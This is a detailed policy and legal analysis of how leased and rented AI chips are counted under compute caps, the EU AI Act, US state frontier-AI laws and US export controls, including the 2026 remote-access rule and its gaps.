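When A subleases 10,000 chips to B, the net count moves them to B for the length of the sublease. In accounting, A removes its right to use the chips from its balance sheet if the sublease passes on substantially all the risks and rewards of that right. But if B takes the chips for only six months of A's five-year lease, A normally keeps the right on its balance sheet. A compute count should move the chips even for a sublease that short, because six months is long enough for a frontier training run. A should remain on record as the intermediary, since its own contract with L continues.

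An idle reservation should normally count for whoever holds it. Suppose A runs only 12,000 of its 30,000 chips. If only metered use counted, the other 18,000 would count for nobody, and A could keep reserving capacity without approaching a limit. If L rents the idle chips to C until A wants them back, they should still count as A's in a cap on what developers could do, while C's chip-hours should count towards whatever model C trains. Under this rule, a developer that reserves extra capacity as insurance uses up its allowance, which seems acceptable because it can give up the reservation.

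An annual average can hide a short period of heavy use. C uses 5,000 chips on average over a year, or 43.8 million chip-hours. It could reach the same total by using all 60,000 of L's unreserved chips for only one month. The GHG Protocol's guidance has companies count a leased asset only for the part of the year in which they lease it, which would also turn 60,000 chips for a month into 5,000 for a year. The average is adequate for measuring total computation. If the chips are H100s running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, both patterns yield about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But C could finish a model in a month with 60,000 chips and would need a year with 5,000. A limit on capacity should therefore use the peak number of chips a customer held or used during the period, with dates, as well as the average. Peaks must not be added into a national total, because two customers may have used the same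 chips in different months.

IFRS 16 treats a joint arrangement itself as the customer. If compute rules did the same, two developers that had both reached their limits could form a joint venture with its own limit. Dividing the venture's chips between the partners by ownership would prevent this and keep the total correct, but it would understate what each partner can do. If two companies train a model together on 40,000 chips, each may end up with the whole model. A rule about the largest cluster available to a company should therefore count all 40,000 chips for each partner.

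A lessor may also have the right to take capacity back. If L can reclaim the chips at any moment, A cannot rely on them for a long training run, and they should count as L's. Otherwise L could lower its count by "renting" chips to a friendly company and recalling them when needed. If L must give long notice, the chips should count as A's until the notice expires. The agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic, for example, provides for 90 days' notice, which is about two-thirds of the longest sensible training run by Rahman's estimate. The record should still include the notice period, because an official estimating how fast L could expand its own training should add the chips L can recall.

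### Whose quota would a leased chip have used?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions, and limited how many most countries could receive. BIS never enforced it. The agency told its officials not to apply the requirements due to take effect in May 2025 and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department later ruled out returning to the policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Parts of the rule were still in the federal code in August 2026, including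 the limits on where companies could place their chips. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces those limits.

The rule is still a useful example, because BIS had to decide whose limit each chip would use. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, faced few restrictions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained under strict controls. Every other country, such as Malaysia or Switzerland, received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its allocation doubled.

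Companies could also apply to become "validated end users", a status that let them receive chips without individual licences. The kind of authorisation a company could get depended on where it or its ultimate parent was headquartered. The owner of the chips had to apply, and the quota depended on the owner's status.

| Owner of a chip in a country such as Malaysia | Limit that the chip would have used |
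|---|---|
| A company without authorisation, buying under a licence | Malaysia's 790 million TPP |
| A "national" validated end user, from almost any country not under embargo | The company's own limit in Malaysia, rising from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027 |
| A "universal" validated end user, from the United States or one of the 18 partners | No fixed number, but at most 7% of the owner's chips in any one such country and 25% in all of them |
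| A buyer of a small quantity under an exception | The buyer's limit of 26.9 million TPP a year |

An American company with universal authorisation also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. All these percentages applied to the total processing performance of chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

The table does not include the lessee. Suppose L's 100,000 chips are H100s in Malaysia, with an aggregate TPP of about 1.58 billion. If L had no authorisation, the chips would have needed twice Malaysia's allocation. If L were an American cloud company with universal authorisation, the chips would have used none of the allocation, but L would have needed about 1.43 million similar chips worldwide to stay within the 7% limit. The reservations held by A and B would not have changed the count in either case.

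A country's allocation therefore did not limit how many chips could be placed there or how much compute its companies could use. Goujon and colleagues point out that countries could get around their caps by working with approved cloud companies. Google, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, could have placed 350,000 in Malaysia, seven times the country's own allocation. Malaysian companies could also have rented compute from Google.

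Because the percentage limits counted chips by owner, chips that a cloud company rented out in the United States still increased the number it could place abroad. A developer such as Anthropic, which owned very few chips, could have placed hardly any abroad under its own authorisation, but it could have rented them there from an approved owner without using any allowance of its own.

A chip stopped counting towards an allocation if it was lost, failed, was relocated or was resold. Removing broken chips makes sense, but a "lost" chip could have been smuggled to China and still be working there. Authorised companies did have to account for such losses in reports to BIS every February and August. Leasing was not one of these reasons for removal, so a leased chip stayed in the owner's count.

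BIS dealt with lessees through conditions instead of quotas. Authorised owners needed its permission to rent out capacity for training certain closed-weight models (models whose weights the developer keeps private) to companies headquartered outside the United States and its 18 partners. The condition applied to models trained on 10²⁶ operations or more. Owners could rent out capacity for inference. Buyers in the partner countries who used the rule's main exception had to promise not to rent such companies enough capacity to train such a model.

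Tencent's cluster near Osaka is a good test of these conditions. Japan was a partner, so a Japanese owner would have used no quota for the 15,000 B200s. Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, which would reach 10²⁶ operations in roughly 86 days at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. So the owner probably could not have kept its promise while renting the whole cluster to Tencent for long. But the condition did not cover models whose weights the developer published. Tencent could have said it planned to publish its weights, and the owner would have had trouble proving otherwise before training ended.

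Under the rule, both the owner and the operator of the chips needed authorisation if they were different companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* included an exception for small quantities, under which an owner from the United States or a partner country could count its chips towards the limit of a different company that would operate them. This would have helped leasing companies that own chips on behalf of many operators, since a single annual limit covered only about 1,700 H100s. It would also have let one owner multiply its allowance by using the limits of several operators.

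### Recording both parties and counting each chip once

No basis is suitable for every rule.

| Purpose | Most suitable basis | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing smuggling and resale | Legal title, checked against location | L is responsible for 100,000 chips |
| Deciding which government can inspect or disconnect | Location | The host country has 100,000 |
| Assigning a duty to monitor and stop forbidden work | Operational control | L, or A for any chips it runs itself |
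| Limiting what a developer could train | Net reserved right, plus peak on-demand use | L 60,000, A 30,000, B 10,000; C's peak checked separately |
| Measuring the compute behind a model | Metered use | Chip-hours for each company |
| Finding everyone with access | All parties, gross | L, A, B and C, with no total |

National totals can count chips by where they are located, which shows what a government could seize, or by where the company with the right to use them is headquartered, which shows what a country's companies could build. Either method is defensible if it is used for every country.

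Regulators could keep one record for each block of chips and use different parts of it for different rules. The record would name the owner, the site, the operator and each company in the chain with a right to use the chips. It would also list the dates of each contract and any notice period for taking the capacity back, and the operator would add the chip-hours. Under a cap, each chip would count toward only one company's total.

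The main advantage is that companies would gain less by changing the form of a contract. A sale and leaseback changes the owner but not the company with the right to use the chips. A clause allowing L to substitute machines changes neither. A regulator that found it had chosen the wrong basis for a cap could also switch to another without collecting everything again. The Diffusion Rule partly took this approach, since it required authorisation for both owner and operator but counted the chips against the quota only once. It had no general record of lessees.

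The objections are mostly practical. Lessors regard their customer lists as trade secrets, and customers may not want rivals or foreign governments to know how much they rent. A complete record would also burden small cloud companies with thousands of customers who each rent a few chips for an afternoon. Regulators could limit both problems by keeping the records confidential and requiring lessors to name only customers who rent more than a set amount, counting each customer's affiliates together. Developers would also have to report their own totals, since a developer could stay below the threshold with every supplier by renting a little from many.

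For a cap on developers, the net reserved right is the best single basis because it covers idle capacity and follows the chips through a sublease. But it misses on-demand capacity. C would have a count of zero during the month in which it used 60,000 chips, and developers would be encouraged to replace reservations with informal promises of access. Adding each customer's peak on-demand use would close that gap. L's count would then have to exclude the chips while C was using them.

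## How do laws on frontier AI models treat compute that a developer rents?

Laws on the most advanced AI models in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois place duties on the company that develops a model, generally once the computation used to train it passes a threshold. A developer therefore has to count everything it ran on rented chips, just as it would on its own. Capacity that it reserved but left idle doesn't count, and a lessor has nothing to count unless it develops models itself. This approach avoids most of the double counting that affects caps on chips, but its weakness is that developers count their own computation.

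### What the EU counts

Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, unless it can persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The Act calls this company the model's "provider", which does not mean a cloud provider. The provider is usually the developer that puts the model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. If ByteDance offered a model in Europe, it would have to count any training it had done on rented chips in Malaysia toward the threshold.

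The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for counting all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
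| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training existing models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "teacher" model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers | No |
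| Safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. By the same logic, it should count the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which was four-fifths of the total for INTELLECT-2. The compute counts even if the developer generated the data months earlier or under a different lease. If it used another company's model to generate the data, it has to estimate the compute used on machines it never rented.

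The exception for distillation is a possible loophole. A developer could spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher model that it never releases, and then train a smaller model to imitate it with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher's training compute would not count towards the smaller model's total. The developer might still have duties for the teacher, because the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company needs it internally to provide a product or service to others.

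For estimates based on hardware, the guidelines use the usual formula (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time), which doesn't depend on who owns the chips. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. Operations count equally at any precision, so a cluster reaches the threshold sooner if it trains in 8-bit numbers.

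A developer may instead estimate the operations from the model's design, for example as 6 × parameters × tokens, which requires no hardware records. With either method, the estimate should be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Large runs require planning, so under the guidelines the developer should estimate its compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer should keep counting for as long as it develops the model. If it uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at first and adds 2 × 10²⁴ a year later on another company's cloud, it must notify the Commission then. The notification must include the estimate, to two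 significant figures, and the method. The guidelines do not require a list of the clouds or data centres.

The threshold did not change in 2026. The European Union amended the AI Act in July but left the articles on classifying these models alone. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) says the Commission planned to review the threshold that year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission had not committed to an update by April. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

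Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for testing and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). On 1 September, it announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Such requests can precede a formal investigation.

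### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train, or begin to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review. That is ten times the EU's threshold. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the compute used to generate it counts.

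New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million in compute, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Dropping the cost test made the law easier to apply to rented compute, because a cost test has to specify which rental price to use. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours under the same assumptions. It would cost about $94 million, below the original threshold, at the $1.34 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contract, and about $165 million, above the threshold, at SemiAnalysis' $2.35 an hour for a one-year contract.

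Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its main addition is annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

California places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the same figure for New York. The revenue test matters for lessees because a start-up with wealthy investors can rent a frontier-scale cluster long before it has much revenue. If it spent $165 million on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Under New York's law, it would still have to publish a transparency report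 when it deployed the model.

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests affiliates could include major investors. This could affect a small developer whose cloud supplier has bought a large stake in it, although a minority stake may not amount to control. Renting chips to a developer would not by itself make the supplier an affiliate.

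### A run split among three clouds

The developer in the earlier example rents 1,200 H100s from each of three cloud providers for 90 days and uses 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. In the EU, it must add up the compute it uses across all three and notify the Commission, probably before training starts, since it knows how many chips it has booked.

A small change in the utilisation the developer expects can change the answer. At 35% instead of 40%, the estimate falls to 9.7 × 10²⁴, just below the 10²⁵ threshold, and the difference is well within the 30% tolerance. The developer would still have to notify later if its own logs showed that it had passed the threshold.

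The run's compute is about a ninth of the American threshold. If the developer instead rented 11,000 H100s from each provider, the total compute would be just over 10²⁶, and California and New York would require the developer to count all of it. Illinois probably would too, because its law is similar.

The rules are less clear when subsidiaries split the work. The EU's guidelines count work done on behalf of a model's provider toward that model, so if two companies in one group each do half of the training, the company that releases the model should count both halves. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue, but its compute test refers to what the developer itself has used or intends to use. The statute has no explicit rule for adding affiliates' compute, though a court might treat the group as one developer, especially if the parent company directed the work.

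### A model trained by a contractor for a client

Suppose a bank hires a specialist firm to train a model, and the specialist rents the chips. If the bank puts the model on the EU market under its own name, it is the provider under the Commission's guidelines. The bank must estimate the compute and notify the Commission, even though the specialist has the leases, logs and invoices. The guidelines don't require the specialist to hand over those records, so the bank should secure access to them in the contract. If a consortium commissions a model, the coordinator is usually responsible, but the Commission decides case by case.

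California's SB 53 is harder to apply. The specialist trained the model, but the bank may have "initiated" the training by ordering it. "Initiated" could equally refer only to a developer whose run is still under way. The bank also paid for the compute without operating it, and SB 53 does not specify whether paying for compute or operating it counts as using it. Both companies could therefore be frontier developers, and each would have to count the full run.

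*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a frontier developer under the act as a person who has trained a frontier model, which suggests that the specialist is the developer. Companies that only deploy or license other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank could try to use this exclusion. The transparency report is due when a frontier developer deploys a model, so if the specialist only trains the model and the bank only deploys it, each could claim that it owes no report. A court might well reject the bank's claim because the bank commissioned the model.

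The choice also affects the revenue test. A contract alone does not make a bank with billions in revenue an affiliate of a specialist with $50 million, so if only the specialist is the developer, the heavier duties may apply to neither company. The same uncertainty is likely in Illinois.

### A developer that builds on another firm's model

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another firm's model normally becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the limit is a third of the EU's threshold for such models, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is six times lower in this example. A company that exceeds the limit for such a model must notify the Commission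 that its version also poses systemic risk.

The one-third rule can leave a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another company modifies it using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on rented chips. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so the second company does not normally become the provider. The first company need not count the added compute because it did not make the modification. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, if it learned about the model.

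Sometimes a company fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, without renting chips or receiving the model's weights. The guidelines leave open whether the company or the original developer has modified the model, but suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor would often favor treating the original developer as the modifier.

SB 53 is less precise about modifications by a different company. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and a second modifies it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds 10²⁶, and the law counts modifications that a developer applies to a "preceding" model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company has. On that reading, nobody has to count the total. New York's law excludes companies that only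 build applications on other firms' models, but retraining a model's weights with that much compute is far more than building an application. New York's law adopts California's model definition, so it probably has the same ambiguity, and Illinois's may too.

### No duty on the cloud provider to confirm the figure

The EU, California and New York laws do not require cloud providers to confirm how much compute a customer used. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that only hosting a model does not make a company a frontier developer in New York. Illinois requires audits of developers but not of their suppliers, though an auditor could ask a developer for its cloud bills. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed duties on operators of large clusters, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

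The European Commission can ask a model's provider for more information, which could include its cloud invoices. These would not show utilisation or which model the chips were training. If the model's provider had estimated its compute from parameters and tokens, the Commission would also need to know how efficiently the run used the hardware before it could compare that estimate with the invoices. The Commission also might not notice if the model's provider had rented from three clouds but supplied invoices from only two.

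## How did US export law come to cover rented compute?

Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, a company may need a licence to send goods, software or technical information out of the United States, or from one foreign country to another (a "reexport"). It may also need one to change who uses them, or for what, within a single foreign country (a "transfer (in-country)"). It isn't obvious that any of this happens when an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia. To regulate renting, BIS had to connect the tenant to some movement of hardware or get a new law from Congress. BIS supported a new law, then issued a rule even though Congress had not passed one.

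### Why renting a computer was not exporting it

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a company that had asked how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. "The service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR," BIS (2009) wrote, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. If the customer sent the results of a computation abroad, the provider was not the exporter.

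Two qualifications in the opinion matter to the present dispute. First, Americans still needed a licence for any service they knew would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons. Second, some computers had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them, even remotely. BIS advised that this bar still applied after a cloud company acquired such a computer, unless the cloud pooled so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. So BIS already believed it could set conditions on the remote use of exported hardware, even though it did not regulate the service itself.

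BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. Cloud companies relied on the two opinions for years.

### The control on chips "for an entity" in China

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed a different route, by which Chinese companies could have avoided the 2022 chip controls by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the entity itself was located.

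The law firm Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) told clients that the rule did not restrict infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, although BIS had asked for comments on regulating them. Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) described a gap that BIS acknowledged in its ability to regulate the training of foundation models. BIS's first question to the public was about IaaS customers who develop large models with dangerous capabilities. The trade association SIIA (2024) replied that overlapping regulations would make it harder for American firms to compete abroad.

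The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then moved part of the control on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, the part covering the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure that the older control was still in force. BIS also issued guidance that month which, according to the National Law Review, directed exporters to scrutinise data centres of more than 10 megawatts. At the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet, 10 megawatts would run about 8,650 H100-equivalents, more than 11 times the capacity at which the remote-access rule now applies.

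A year later BIS confirmed that the older control was still in force. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, explained that BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never extended to chips for companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. It did not mention renting.

BIS did let "bona fide operators" of data centres that had already received such chips continue using and servicing them "until further notice", but it did not define a bona fide operator. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group* interprets this relief as protection from General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on dealing in unlawfully exported goods.

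By then BIS was also using licence conditions to regulate remote access. A January 2026 rule on licences to sell certain chips to China required applicants to list remote users in China and other specified countries (Federal Register, 2026). It also required the buyer of the chips to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress considered a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, to let the agency control remote access to technology as well as exports of it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026.

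BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but the bill had not become law by 18 November. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What the remote-access rule requires

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments (until 19 January 2027). BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale considers this unusual statement a sign that the government was divided.

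The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a licence when all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
2. The items are going to a data centre, in any foreign country.
3. The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP "to or for" companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
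4. The person making the export, reexport or transfer has "knowledge" of this.

The embargoed countries, which BIS calls Country Group D:5, are China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and 19 others. The rule covers chips above certain performance levels. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, lists Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell chips and AMD's MI300X among them, and says that slower AI chips are outside the rule.

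Most of these chips are made in Taiwan. BIS claims jurisdiction over them under its foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The EAR normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts, but section 744.24 removes that exemption, so a foreign server maker cannot avoid the EAR by building the chips into a machine that has little other American content.

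No licence exceptions apply, and BIS will consider each application case by case. That is more lenient, at least on paper, than its policy on selling chips to Chinese companies. For those sales, BIS starts from a presumption of denial for all but certain less powerful chips, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, but this exemption does not extend to section 744.24. A supplier that files the reports can therefore send chips to an American cloud company in Malaysia without a licence, unless the supplier knows that the data centre will serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

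### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

The National Law Review converted the threshold into the number of chips or racks needed to exceed it.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
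| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Renting 758 H100s at SemiAnalysis' price of $2.35 an hour each would cost about $16 million a year. Working in 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, they perform 758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would take 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 386 days, to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They would get about a third of the way there in four and a half months, which Rahman calculates is the longest sensible training run.

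The threshold is therefore far too low to single out frontier training, and it also catches clusters used for fine-tuning, experiments and serving finished models. But a low threshold makes it harder to split a large job across sites. A developer that wanted 13,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks, would need at least 18 unconnected sites to keep each one below the limit.

BIS also has to decide whether to add different customers' access together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s at the same data centre. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. WilmerHale describes the calculation as covering all restricted companies' access at a site, and the plural "companies" in the rule supports that reading. AnJie Broad thinks the text leaves open whether to count each customer separately. Counting separately would let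 a data centre serve any number of small Chinese customers without its suppliers needing a licence.

### Which customers count as Chinese?

Whether the rule covers a company depends on its headquarters and ultimate parent, not just where it is registered. INF Tech is covered because its headquarters are in Shanghai. The Singaporean shell company that Alibaba uses to deal with Megaspeed is covered because of its ultimate parent, even though that parent owns it through a Cayman Islands company. AnJie Broad advises that Chinese founders, employees or minority shareholders do not by themselves bring a foreign company under the rule.

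Borderline companies are harder to classify. Suppose a Chinese technology group spins off its AI laboratory as a Singapore company but keeps 40% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the directors. If "ultimate parent" refers to majority ownership, the laboratory is no longer covered. But under a note to section 744.24, data centres are expected to check whether persons in the restricted countries have "direct or indirect ownership or control" of a customer. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using restructurings and spin-offs to avoid the rule.

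Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to treat control as well as ownership as part of the ultimate-parent test. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that Chinese individuals or companies own or control. That reading would cover the Singaporean laboratory and might cover a start-up in Singapore whose controlling founder lives in Shanghai. The condition in the rule's main text is narrower, so a supplier could learn of such control and still be unsure whether it needs a licence.

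### Linked sites and intermediaries

The 12 million TPP threshold also applies across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay below it simply by placing a customer's chips in several buildings. Linked data centers are separate sites connected by a network so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". The connection may be purely digital. Common ownership alone does not link two sites, according to AnJie Broad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

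This definition suits a cloud company that runs its sites as one system, but it is less suited to a tenant that links the sites itself. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers and train one model across all of them with a method such as DiLoCo. The sites would share a workload, but the providers would not be balancing or pooling anything, and probably would not know about each other. BIS could argue that the tenant's software makes the sites a unified whole. Even if BIS won that argument, no supplier would have "knowledge" of the link unless the tenant disclosed it.

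The rule deals more directly with intermediaries. The word "for" in "to or for" extends it to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or supplies that company with models. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean reseller or paying a Singaporean contractor to do the training. AnJie Broad advises companies to find out who asked for the training, who decides what it involves, and who receives the model.

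The phrase about supplying models could apply much more broadly. If an Indian developer rents 1,000 H100s in Mumbai and sells access to its chatbot to businesses in 40 countries, including China, it is "providing" a model to a Chinese company. Read literally, the phrase might cover the whole cluster because of that one customer. BIS may have meant only models that developers make for Chinese clients. WilmerHale notes that the provision at least obliges suppliers to investigate customers further down the supply chain.

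### New tenants in old data centres

BIS treats a change from a permitted use of chips to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. Otherwise, a data centre could avoid export controls by buying chips for local customers and renting them to a Chinese company a year later. The operator must apply for the licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

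Suppliers also have to find out about their customers' customers. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. Under the new rule, an exporter must also get information about a foreign data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This largely reverses the position of 2009, when a cloud provider did not have to ask where its customers came from.

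The presumption gives the exporter a reason to question the data centre, which may get no chips if it doesn't answer. The presumption is less useful when the data centre answers falsely or has believed a tenant's false answer. BIS can also inform a supplier by letter that particular items or customers require a licence, which removes any dispute about what the supplier knew.

### The 90-day deadline

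The rule sets a deadline for data centres that already had Chinese tenants. Those that provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies before the rule appeared and want to continue must have a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". AnJie Broad stresses that an operator must have obtained the licence by then, not just applied for it.

The rule does not define "significant", but WilmerHale and A&O Shearman think BIS probably had the 12 million threshold in mind. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 1 December confirming the February date for some existing operators and promising to review their requests case by case.

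It is not clear what law an operator would break by missing the deadline. If a data centre received its chips in 2025 and has rented them to the same Chinese company ever since, nobody is exporting the chips, and neither their user nor their use has changed, so there is no transfer. WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition these licences would exempt operators from. AnJie Broad nevertheless warns that BIS might treat continued service as an unauthorised change of use and fine the operator or put it on the Entity List. BIS can more easily carry out the threat of export restrictions, because it can refuse the operator's future chip shipments without proving that the old rental was illegal. That threat is weaker against an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

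### The exception for recommender systems

Social media companies and online shops use many chips to decide which videos or products to show each user. Section 744.24 does not require a licence if the data centre provides computing power to restricted companies only for such "commercial recommender systems" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest items. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

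This exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main product, TikTok, depends on recommendations. But the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A cluster used for both would not qualify, but a lessor would normally have to rely on what ByteDance told it about how the chips were used. A sustained training run might produce a recognisable pattern of power use and network traffic, though a smaller job would be easier to miss.

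### An absolute test and a relative one

BIS used the same document to reinterpret the 2023 control in section 744.23. In its view, chips were always "for" a Chinese company if that company was the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, which it takes to mean using more than half of the compute there. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the control "has never been limited" to chips for which a restricted company was the recipient or end user in the ordinary sense.

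Section 744.24 sets a fixed threshold of 12 million TPP, however large the data centre is, while the test in section 744.23 depends only on the share, not the amount. A site can therefore meet either test without meeting the other, as these invented examples show.

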